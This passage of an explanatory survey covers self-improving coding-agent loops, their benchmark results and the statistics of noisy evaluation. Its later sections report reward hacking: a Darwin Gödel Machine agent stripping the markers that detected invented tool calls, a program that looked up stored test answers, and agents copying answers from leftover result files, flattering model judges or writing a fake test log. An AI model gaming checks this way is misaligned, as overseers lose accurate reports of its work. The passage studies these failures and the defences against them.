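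Wang and colleagues then gave the three systems the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests. For SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. For Polyglot, they used a large and a small version of Qwen3-Coder. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot, 59 tasks | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
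| Starting agent | 24 (40.0%) | – | 12 (20.3%) | – |
| SICA | 30 (50.0%) | Did not finish | 15 (25.4%) | 572 |
| DGM | 32 (53.3%) | 1,231 | 16 (27.1%) | 2,385 |
| HGM | 34 (56.7%) | 517 | 18 (30.5%) | 347 |

SICA's SWE-bench run began to fail repeatedly after 360 tests because its requests no longer fitted in the context window. HGM's lead over DGM is only two tasks on each benchmark, which is too small to show that HGM finds better agents. The difference in computing time is much clearer, with DGM using 2.4 times as much as HGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as much on Polyglot. Much of this difference probably comes from HGM's scheduling, since it can run edits and tests in parallel without waiting for a batch to finish. The experiment does not show how much the choice of parents contributed.

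### HGM on more tasks and other models

A larger run used all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. With GPT-5 mini, the agent improved from solving 53.2% of the problems (266) to 61.4% (307). HGM used these same problems to search for and select the agent, so the final score may be somewhat too high.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems of which 93 also appear in SWE-bench Verified. On the 207 problems that the search had not used, the starting agent solved 72 (34.8%) and the evolved agent solved 83 (40.1%), so the improvement extended beyond the problems in the search. SWE-agent, the best human-designed agent with officially checked results on SWE-bench Lite, solved 82 with the same model.

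With GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, the evolved agent solved 101 of the 207 unseen problems (48.8%). The leading official entry, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 100. On all 300 problems, the evolved agent solved 172 (57.3%) and SWE-agent solved 170 (56.7%). Wang and colleagues call this human-level agent design. The evolved agent matches a good human-made scaffold here, but the two entries use different models, so the comparison does not show how much the scaffold contributed to either score.

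Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on SWE-bench-Live Lite, which uses more recent problems that models are less likely to have memorised. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it scored 27.0% (81 of 300 tasks), compared with 24.7% (74 tasks) for the previous leader. They give no score for the starting agent on this benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to HGM's edits.

### Cheaper evidence about new agents

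HGM runs few tests on each agent, which can make some agents look better than they are. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, point out that HGM chooses the test tasks at random, so an agent that happens to get easy ones scores well by luck. Wang and colleagues also observed that easy tasks finish sooner, so many agents passed their first ten tests and then did worse. This effect had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

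Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, tests every agent on the same tasks. It also gets an early estimate of a new agent's quality from another language model, which compares the agent's code with that of up to ten strong agents from the archive, one at a time, without seeing any benchmark tasks. A statistical model turns the wins and losses into a ranking. SIFT then chooses parents based on this ranking, their test scores and how often they have already been parents. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6.

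SIFT started from DGM's first agent and, after 30 edits and 42 CPU-hours, produced one that solved 79 of the 225 Polyglot tasks (35.1%). Three further runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above DGM's 30.7% after 80 edits. Both systems used o3-mini to solve the tasks, but SIFT's edits came from GPT-5 mini and DGM's from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so SIFT's higher scores may be partly due to the model that wrote its edits.

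### Comparing attempts before making an edit

DGM and HGM both base each edit on a single failure. A failure may have many causes, some of which have more to do with the task than with the agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced MGM, which chooses parents much as HGM does but can also show the agent two attempts side by side.

MGM makes three kinds of edit:

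- *Clonal mutation* uses one failed attempt, as in the earlier systems.
- *Reaction-norm mutation* compares the same agent's attempts at two tasks, at least one of which failed. If both failed in the same way, the agent probably has a general weakness.
- *Cross-lineage hybridization* compares attempts at the same task by agents from different branches of the archive. If one succeeded, the agent that failed uses the successful attempt as a guide for editing its own code.

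When all three are possible, MGM chooses the first with probability 0.10 and each of the others with probability 0.45. The comparisons require no extra tests because the attempts are already in the archive.

In one case, two branches had failed a JavaScript exercise called "queen-attack". A later agent in one branch solved it after learning to treat tests as exact specifications, down to the wording of error messages. MGM showed that agent's attempt to an agent in the other branch. The second agent's edited child then solved the exercise too. MGM did not copy code between them, so the second agent had to work out the useful behaviour and build its own version.

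Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show why comparisons could help. Suppose that a scaffold has L = 100 parts, each either sound or faulty, and that every task depends on k = 5 of them. After one failure there are five suspects. If two failures have the same cause, the fault must be in a part that both tasks use, and the expected number of such parts is

1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1) = 1 + 16/99 ≈ 1.16

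When only one part is faulty, the chance that an edit targets it rises from 20% to at least 86%. The calculation assumes that the two failures have a common cause, which an agent cannot be sure of from real logs. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which MGM did better, but they set the advantage of comparative edits in advance. The simulations therefore show what such an advantage would achieve, but whether it exists can only be tested by the experiments with real agents.

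In those experiments, HGM and MGM each had 200 tests and 24 edits, and both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the model. The Polyglot percentages are again consistent with a total of 59 tasks. For the last two columns, Liu and colleagues tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot, without further edits, on SWE-bench Multilingual and on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in larger projects.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot, 59 tasks | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks |
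|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 41 (68.3%) | 30 (50.8%) | 10 (16.7%) | 25 (41.7%) |
| HGM | 44 (73.3%) | 46 (77.9%) | 8 (13.3%) | 26 (43.3%) |
| MGM | 47 (78.3%) | 55 (93.2%) | 16 (26.7%) | 33 (55.0%) |

The Polyglot result also holds on the full benchmark, where MGM's agent solved 210 of 225 tasks (93.3%). At least 150 of the solved tasks were among the roughly 165 not used in the search. The same model solved only about half of the smaller set with the starting scaffold, which evidently kept it from using much of its ability.

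The evolved agents also outperformed the starting agent when run with other models. Liu and colleagues took the agents from the SWE-bench search and ran them on the same 60 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The starting agent solved 27, HGM's agent 42 and MGM's 45. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 30, 36 and 40. With both models, HGM's agent achieved most of the gain that MGM's agent made over the starting agent.

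It is less certain that the comparisons caused MGM's lead. The full system solved 55 of the 59 Polyglot tasks, compared with 47 without reaction-norm mutation and 44 without cross-lineage hybridization. The version without hybridization also scored below HGM's 46, even though it could still compare an agent's attempts at different tasks. Either this kind of comparison does not help by itself, or results vary a good deal from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do few repeated runs.

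Comparisons also help only if the model can interpret them. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised in coding, the starting agent solved 20 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, while HGM's agent solved 24 and MGM's solved 25. This model does worse than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on tests of mathematics and science. Liu and colleagues suggest that it can write the edits but is less able to work out from the logs what needs to change.

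## What a runnable environment tells the agent, and how many trials a decision needs

In systems such as DGM and HGM, the record of a test run helps an agent write its next edit, and the run's result counts towards the score that guides the search. One failed run can reveal a fault, but a decision based on scores often needs more runs than these systems made.

### What running the code adds to reading it

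Running code shows an agent the error messages, failed tests and actual output that it would otherwise have to predict from reading the code. *TTHE* (2026), which describes a system that changes a scaffold during use, lists what a full record of a run contains: the text sent to the model, the model's replies, every tool call and its result, intermediate files, and errors. From this record, an agent can tell which tools the model used and whether its recovery code ever ran. The agent can also change one thing and, with little effort, repeat the run in a fresh copy of the project to see the effect.

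A run can finish without an error and still give a wrong answer, and *TTHE* warns that several versions of a scaffold may agree on a wrong result. The agent therefore also needs tests that check for the right behaviour.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured how much full records of earlier runs help an agent improve a scaffold. Claude Code edited the scaffold around a fixed model that sorts texts into categories, such as the criminal charge in a legal case. When Claude Code could read only the code and scores of earlier scaffolds, its median scaffold reached 34.6% accuracy on the tasks used in the search. Adding model-written summaries of the runs raised this only to 34.9%, perhaps because a summary can easily leave out the detail that explains a failure. Adding the full records instead raised it to 50.0%.

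Agents often explain a failure without checking the explanation. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan, 2026) examined 134 attempts to improve an agent that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The editing model proposed a cause for the failure in 44 attempts but tested it in only 15 of those.

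When Lean reports an unknown name, the model may have failed to define it, or the scaffold may have cut out the definition before submitting the proof. Telling the model to define the name addresses only the first cause. Comparing the model's reply with the submitted file shows which one occurred.

Jiang and colleagues built a system that runs such checks when a failure keeps returning or an edit reverses an earlier one. It solved 71.2% of 48 held-out Lean problems, compared with 49.4% for an ordinary loop with the same 24-hour budget. When the system could write explanations but not run checks, its score fell by 7.8 points. On a second set of tasks, which used the Verus tool to verify Rust programs, its score fell by 26.2 points, which left it no better than the ordinary loop.

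The choice of tasks to check matters too. *VERSE* (2026) reports on an optimiser that ran checks only on tasks the current agent failed, so those checks could not show whether an edit had broken a task the agent used to pass.

Without outside feedback, a model tends to reword its earlier answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an experiment in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change from round to round fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round raised it again.

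Programming suits self-editing because runs are quick, cheap and repeatable. Other work often lacks at least one of these advantages. A program cannot reliably test whether an essay is persuasive, and a laboratory experiment may take weeks to give a clear answer. Even in software, today's tests cannot show whether code will be easy to change in two years. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that can run fifty experiments a month, where choosing the right fifty matters more than having thousands of proposals.

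### Self-Harness: from failure records to tested edits

In *Self-Harness*, the same fixed model solves the tasks and edits its own scaffold, in three stages. It first attempts a set of tasks and groups the failures that share both a final cause and the behaviour behind it. Two runs that timed out can land in different groups if, for example, one kept repeating a failed command and the other spent its time on a long download.

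Next, the model receives these groups, along with a list of behaviours to preserve and edits it has already tried. It writes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. For example, one group of failures came from runs that ended without a required file. In one run, Qwen3.5 wrote a script, failed to edit it, deleted it and stopped. The model then added a scaffold rule that responds to tool errors by reminding the agent to create any missing file. With the edited scaffold, the agent rebuilt the script and checked its output.

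The last stage is regression testing, which checks that an edit has not broken anything. The system tests each edit on the original tasks and on a second set whose records the model never sees. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and at least one of them is positive.

It then merges the accepted edits and starts the next round. The final results on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 were:

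| Model | Tasks with visible records | Tasks with hidden records |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

*Self-Harness* uses scores on the second set to decide which edits to keep, so that set is not fully held out, although the paper calls it held-out and the model never reads records from it. The rule rejects any edit that lowers the score on either set, so some of the improvement on both sets results from the rule itself.

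The percentages are consistent with 21 hidden tasks attempted twice each, which would mean MiniMax M2.5 went from 17 to 26 successes in 42 attempts, Qwen3.5 from 10 to 16, and GLM-5 from 18 to 24. Each gain has a large margin of error, but chance is less likely to explain all three than any one alone.

Results on other benchmarks varied widely. On AppWorld, where agents work across several simulated apps, GLM-5 rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 hidden tasks, a gain far too large to be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, it had one extra success in 66 attempts at the hidden tasks. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a stronger agent and tested it on a different benchmark, where the net gain was only 0.3 points.

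### How luck affects a score

Suppose an agent has a true pass rate of p = 50% and attempts n = 60 tasks. The *standard error*, which measures how far its score typically falls from the true rate, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 points. HGM's lead of two tasks over DGM, for comparison, was 3.3 points.

Choosing the best of many variants makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 variants all have a true solve rate of 50%, and each gets an independent score with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will score about 1.87 × 6.5 ≈ 12 points too high. It will appear to solve 62% of tasks but would solve about 50% of new ones.

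In practice, some variants really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. In a simplified form, the real share is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the variants' true pass rates and e is the standard error. If s is 3 points, the best of 20 variants leads the average by about 13.3 points on 60 tasks, but only 2.4 of those points are real. With 240 tasks, the apparent lead shrinks to 8.2 points and the real lead grows to 3.8. More testing makes the winner look less impressive, but it also picks a better winner.

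Both calculations assume that the variants' errors are independent. Many systems test every variant on the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises all the scores and barely affects the ranking. But scores also vary between runs of the same agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score on the full benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting that makes a model's output least random.

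A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would grow to 1.5 × √(500/60) ≈ 4.3 points on 60 similar tasks. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good variants would then look about 8 points better than it is, even if all of them attempted the same tasks.

Small gains take many runs to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 full runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes four times as many, about 36. Thirty-six runs of 500 tasks make 18,000 attempts, which would cost about $105,000 at DGM's cost per task.

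### Paired comparisons and fresh tasks

A *paired comparison* reduces the error without extra runs. Both versions of an agent attempt the same tasks, and the analysis compares their results task by task. If A and B are the two versions' results on a task, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows why this helps:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. An analysis that ignores the pairing leaves this term out and overstates the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends pairing wherever possible.

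Suppose an old agent solves 31 of 60 tasks and a new one solves 35 of the same 60. Both agents solve 27 of them, so the new agent alone solves eight and the old agent alone solves four. The gain is 6.7 percentage points. Its standard error is 5.7 points if the analysis pairs the results by task, and 9.1 if it treats the two sets of results as independent.

That improves precision, but not enough to establish whether the new agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any of the 12 tasks on which they differ, and the new agent would win at least eight of them about 19% of the time.

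The number of trials can also depend on how clear the evidence is. *PACE* (2026) describes a test that works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 whenever the new agent wins a task that the old one loses, and by 0.5 when the reverse happens. If the new agent is no better, the stake does not grow on average. At the usual 5% error level, the system accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, so a large improvement needs few trials. But the 5% limit applies to each decision, so false acceptances can add up over a long run.

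Pairing also does not correct for choosing the luckiest of many edits or reusing the same tasks every round, but using fresh tasks does. Hu and Tang ran loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, handling banking requests and solving school mathematics problems. When the loops used 16 tasks to choose edits, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

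Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget.

Stricter rules for accepting edits did not help in these experiments. With 16 tasks, a standard paired test at the 5% level rejected so many useful edits that it lowered final accuracy at sorting questions by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another, compared with keeping any edit that scored better. A loop may therefore do better by accepting some bad edits, as long as someone measures the final result on fresh tasks. Hu and Tang did not test coding agents, whose runs are longer and probably noisier.

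### A checking program against a model judge

*Local-First RSI* (Wang and Kong, 2026) describes LDV-RSI, a loop that runs entirely on one laptop. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrites a prompt, and a 4-billion-parameter model uses that prompt to condense pieces of text. A checking program gives each result up to 2 points for keeping certain items and rules. The model that rewrites the prompt cannot see or change this program.

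Early versions of the loop went 30 rounds without accepting an edit, even though edits were raising the average score. One cause was pass-or-fail scoring, which could not show partial gains. Another was a statistical test that pooled scores from all the texts, so differences between easy and hard texts hid the differences between prompts.

Wang and Kong introduced a finer score and a paired test. For each text, the test averages the scores from five trials with each prompt and subtracts the old prompt's average from the new prompt's. If the prompts were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the one observed. The loop accepts an edit if this happens less than 5% of the time.

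With five texts, for example, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs. If the new prompt does better on all five, only one of the 32, or about 3.1%, gives a gain that large. With four texts, the lowest possible figure is 1/16, or 6.25%, so even an edit that improved every text would fail. The first edit the loop accepted raised the score by 0.833, with a figure of 3.1%.

The editing model also needed better information. When it received only a list of missing items, it suggested the same vague repair for more than ten rounds. Wang and Kong then added one verbatim example of a failed result, and the loop immediately began accepting edits.

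A later experiment weakens the case for word-for-word examples. From a starting score of about 0.65, three runs given failed examples word for word averaged 1.73, three given a summary of what earlier edits had tried and achieved averaged 1.69, and three given both averaged 1.59. Scoring the same prompt twice could change the result by up to 0.4, so these averages are too close to rank. An editor seems to need some informative account of past failures, but this experiment does not show that the account has to be verbatim.

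Wang and Kong also compared the checking program with a model judge. They prepared one real improvement, taken from an edit that the loop had accepted earlier, and several false ones written to please a judge. The judge, a model with 32 billion weights, marked each condensed text from 0 to 10. In one of three trials, the results were:

| Edit | Change in program's score | Program keeps it? | Change in judge's mark | Judge keeps it? |
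|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | +1.07 | Yes | −0.07 | No |
| Flattering phrases | +0.13 | No | +3.00 | Yes |
| Words from the marking criteria | −0.20 | No | +2.27 | Yes |
| Attractive formatting | 0.00 | No | +2.73 | Yes |

Over the three trials, the program rejected all 11 false improvements and accepted the real one every time. The judge accepted 8 of the 11 but never the real one. The 11 cases came from only five different edits, since three of those edits appeared in every trial.

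The comparison was also biased toward the program, because the program's own score defined what counted as a real improvement. Even so, the judge gave high marks to texts that had lost required items, so its marks were a poor guide for this task. A larger judge might do better. Wang and Kong also point out that their method excludes work that no program can score, such as open-ended writing.

### Improving an agent without scoring it

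Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid testing every edited agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. Their system, ELITE, receives no information about how its edited agents perform on programming tasks.

In each of ten rounds, the model reads the current agent's code and writes seven proposals, each addressing one weakness. The agent implements every proposal in a separate copy of itself. A program discards copies that do not compile or load. The agent then reads descriptions of the remaining copies and the full code of the most promising ones, works out which changes fit together, and writes one new version that combines them. If the new version passes stricter checks, it replaces the current agent.

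In one round, the agent's shell tool did not report whether a command had failed, and it timed out when a command produced a lot of output. One copy fixed the reporting and another fixed the timeout. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of output from a test command, along with the correct failure code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and HGM, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model and running each system three times:

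| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Task attempts during search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

With Qwen-3.7-Plus as the model, ELITE's score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 33.3% to 45.6%, compared with 50.0% for DGM and 48.3% for HGM. ELITE trailed HGM by less than two tasks. Unlike ELITE, DGM and HGM had also used those 60 tasks to guide their searches, which may have inflated their scores. On the other benchmarks, ELITE led by only a few tasks.

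ELITE still depends on running code. Its checks compile and load each copy. The stricter ones also run the agent through short prepared scenarios to see whether it calls tools in the right order and stops when it should. Without these checks, the final agent scored below the starting agent on all three benchmarks, with 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, 51.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot. The agent that writes the edits also has a shell, so it can test code as it works.

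Task scores can still help. In a single run of another version, the system tested all seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in each round and kept the best one. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, above ELITE's 85.6%, but did worse on SWE-bench Verified (70.0%) and Polyglot (62.0%). Thirty tasks is a small sample for choosing among seven copies. If all seven had a true pass rate of 80% and their scores were independent, the best would score about 10 points above that rate by luck, on average.

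ELITE works best when a programmer could spot the faults by reading the code, and the simple starting agent had many such faults. In a run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first accepted version raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four later versions added only five points between them, and two lowered the score. ELITE could not detect those losses, and the researchers found them only by testing the versions afterwards. They suggest that once the visible faults are gone, the remaining ones may depend more on how the agent behaves during real tasks.

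## Why the loop needs a clear objective and a score the agent cannot game

Unlike ELITE, a loop that scores its agents can notice when an edit makes them worse, but only if the loss shows up in the score. In simplified form, the score of a scaffold Σ is

M(Σ) = G(Σ) + B(Σ) + luck

where G is how well the agent does what people want and B is what it gains from faults in the measurement. More test runs reduce the luck but leave B as it was, because the same fault pays out in every run. The loop cannot tell an edit that raises B by ten points from one that raises G by ten points, and the first kind is often easier to find. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: raising the score without doing more of what the score was meant to measure.

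Reward hacking can happen without any intent to cheat. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a code-rating model's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the marking criteria with placeholder text, and the model then returned prose without ratings. The test software filled each gap with a default rating of 3. Because 3 was closer to the typical reference score than the model's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop kept the broken instructions.

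A wrong answer key can do more lasting damage. In another of Wahi's loops, a software bug marked some contract clauses as acceptable although human reviewers had found violations. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses lost points for it. In a single evaluation, the bug would only have produced a wrong score, but the loop responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

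### From formal proof to the agent's own opinion

Evaluators differ in how easily an agent can raise its score without doing better work. Proof checkers such as Lean are the hardest to game, because persuasive wording has no effect on them. But the statement to be proved can still be wrong. Suppose people require a proof that a sorting program's output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so they must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Nobody can write such requirements for a good scaffold, so self-editing loops rely on weaker evaluators.

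*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 tasks, which ranged from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run the visible tests, which checked individual features. The hidden tests combined the same features but added no new requirements. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, yet Claude Code's scores on the hidden tests were 43 to 48 points lower.

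Most of these gaps came from poor design. In one database program, each type of query worked on its own, but the program's parts did not share the information needed to combine query types. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Deliberate exploits were rare, but in one case the search chose an exploit over a working program. The task was to write a C compiler. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained no compiler. It looked up each visible test program in a table and returned a stored answer, so it scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. The search chose this version because it used only the visible test score. It was improving a program rather than an agent, but a self-editing loop selects versions in the same way.

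Adding visible tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the database task's gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but the compiler task's gap grew by 25. Hidden tests are also finite, so a small gap does not prove that a program is correct.

The agent must also be unable to see the hidden tests or their answers. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a set of contracts, while the same agent passed 32 without file access. The copying came to light because one faulty case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would do. Wahi now plants such impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

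Model judges are easier to fool than tests because wording can sway them. LDV-RSI's judge, for example, accepted most of the planted false improvements. One of Wahi's loops made its agent put certain legal terms in every explanation because a judge favoured them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding violations.

Better instructions for the judge may not help. Wahi spent four rounds refining a judge's criteria for rating code, and its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 25 of 54 projects to 23. Having the judge write its reasons before its rating raised agreement to 28, but that gain is small, and a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores. Wahi therefore lets the judge reject an edit but never overrule a fixed check, such as a comparison of pass rates before and after. In about 50 rounds, the fixed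 checks stopped 13 edits.

An agent's evaluation of its own work is the weakest kind, since the model that made a mistake also has to recognise it. Sakana AI reports that an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a log of a test run that had never happened. The log stayed in the agent's context window, and the agent later took it as evidence that its code had passed.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a check for invented tool output

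When the context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its supposed result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search to see whether DGM could fix this. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent earned one point if the log showed no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model.

The software added special markers to the record of each real tool call so that it could detect calls the model had made up. A model that makes up a call tends to imitate the records it has read, including their markers, so markers in the model's own text revealed a made-up call.

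Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average of 1.67 points by legitimate means, such as removing invented results from the model's text. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after two edits because it had removed the markers from the records, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the check could no longer detect them.

The score alone would have put this agent first. The researchers discovered the problem because DGM stores every edit, so they could see how the agent got its score. They had hidden the checking code from the agents, which made gaming less common, but this agent could still game the score because the check relied on records that the agent's own code produced.

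### Answers written into the instructions

An agent can also game a benchmark without tampering with the evaluator. In Henry Pan's engineering experiment of May 2026, the agent wrote answers to particular benchmark tasks into its own instructions. The model can then copy the answer when one of those tasks comes up again.

Suppose an agent solves 30 of 60 tasks and then stores the answers to six that it failed. It now scores 60% on the benchmark but still solves about half of new tasks. Testing it on new tasks would expose this, but repeated runs or a paired comparison on the same tasks would not.

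It is sometimes hard to tell a lesson from an answer. "Check how this project stores dates" could help with many tasks, while "change line 80 of this file" helps with one. An editor that studies individual failures can drift from writing the first kind of note to writing the second without intending to cheat.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) treats writing the search tasks into the scaffold as a softer form of reward hacking. Its system copies the scoring files before each edit and restores them afterwards, so an agent's changes to them do not last. This does not stop an agent from memorising answers, so the system also keeps held-out tasks that the editing model never sees. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes adding the grading tests to the agent's environment only after the agent has finished. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), software scans web pages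 and command output for leaked answers, and a model then audits the full record of each run. The audit can catch tricks that the scan misses, but it still relies on a model's judgement.

Editing an agent to score higher does not always make it more likely to cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that in AIDE², which selected agents using a separate signal from the one they saw, reward hacking on held-out tasks fell from 55% to 32% over successive versions.

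### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: changing the evaluator during the search

The longer a loop runs against one evaluator, the more of the evaluator's weaknesses it can find. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved an agent that writes research papers, with a model reviewer deciding which to accept. When the reviewer stayed fixed, it ended up accepting all 75 test papers.

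Their system, RQGM, lets the evaluators evolve too. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. RQGM chooses parents as HGM does, but each entry in its archive contains evaluators as well as agents. The search works as follows:

1. For a period called an *epoch*, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents, so their scores are comparable.
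2. Meanwhile, the system edits other evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a set of examples with known answers. For papers, these are past decisions to accept or reject.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best result on the anchor takes over. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
4. After a change, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator. The agents remain in the archive and get new scores when the search returns to them.

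For papers, RQGM also collects the machine-written papers that the previous reviewer accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score is then

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ and p₋ are its accuracy on human papers with "accept" and "reject" decisions, and r is the share of the collected papers that it rejects.

Iacob and colleagues compared RQGM with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. DeepSWE is a benchmark of long programming tasks.

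| Work | Fixed evaluators | RQGM | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 held-out tasks | 21 (75.0%) | 23 (82.1%) | Tests |
| Polyglot, 166 held-out tasks | 116 (69.9%) | 119 (71.7%) | Tests |
| Research papers, 100 per system | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four model reviewers |
| Olympiad proofs, 20 problems | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three model graders |

For programming, the score still included ordinary tests, along with the verdicts of an evolving code reviewer. The leads of two and three tasks are too small to show that adding the reviewer produces better agents. On DeepSWE, the reviewer's verdicts also may not have caused the lead. Every reviewer before the last one accepted nearly all patches, including those that failed the tests, and the best coding agent appeared after only three of the 11 changes of reviewer. Most successful edits changed code that the coder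 and reviewer shared, so work on the reviewer may have improved the coder directly.

The result for papers is much larger. RQGM's best writer used about five times as much computing as the comparison writer, but another RQGM writer used nearly the same amount as the comparison writer and had 38.8% of its papers accepted. One of the four final reviewers came from RQGM, but the best writer still leads without that reviewer, averaging 43.7% against the comparison writer's 25.7%.

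RQGM's lead in proofs is less secure. RQGM needed about four times as much computing to achieve it, and at a lower budget it only equalled the search with fixed evaluators. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that had evolved with the system, RQGM's best prover scored 4.03, about the same as an existing human-designed system (4.08).

No human experts judged the new papers or proofs. The results show that RQGM's writer scores well with several model reviewers, including some it did not evolve with, but not that its papers are better science. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the work, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the team considers it preliminary and wants to see longer searches.

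Changing the evaluator moves much of the problem of a flawed score to the anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor confines them to the judgements it contains. An evaluator can also do well on the anchor and still misjudge what the agents produce. The reviewer from the comparison search agreed with 88% of the human decisions, more than any other reviewer tested, yet it accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones.

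The reviewer that RQGM trained on the collected papers corrected this imbalance, accepting about 30% of both machine-written and human-written papers. It agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. But nobody had checked whether the collected papers were bad, and the formula rewards a reviewer for rejecting all of them, including any good ones. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two kinds of papers are equally good, which the experiment did not test.

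The move is still useful because collecting 100 past decisions is easier than writing down everything that makes a paper good, and some tricks that worked on the old evaluator fail on a new one. The loop can then make progress for longer before its score becomes a poor measure of quality, as long as people keep checking the anchor against new work.

### Work without a clear score

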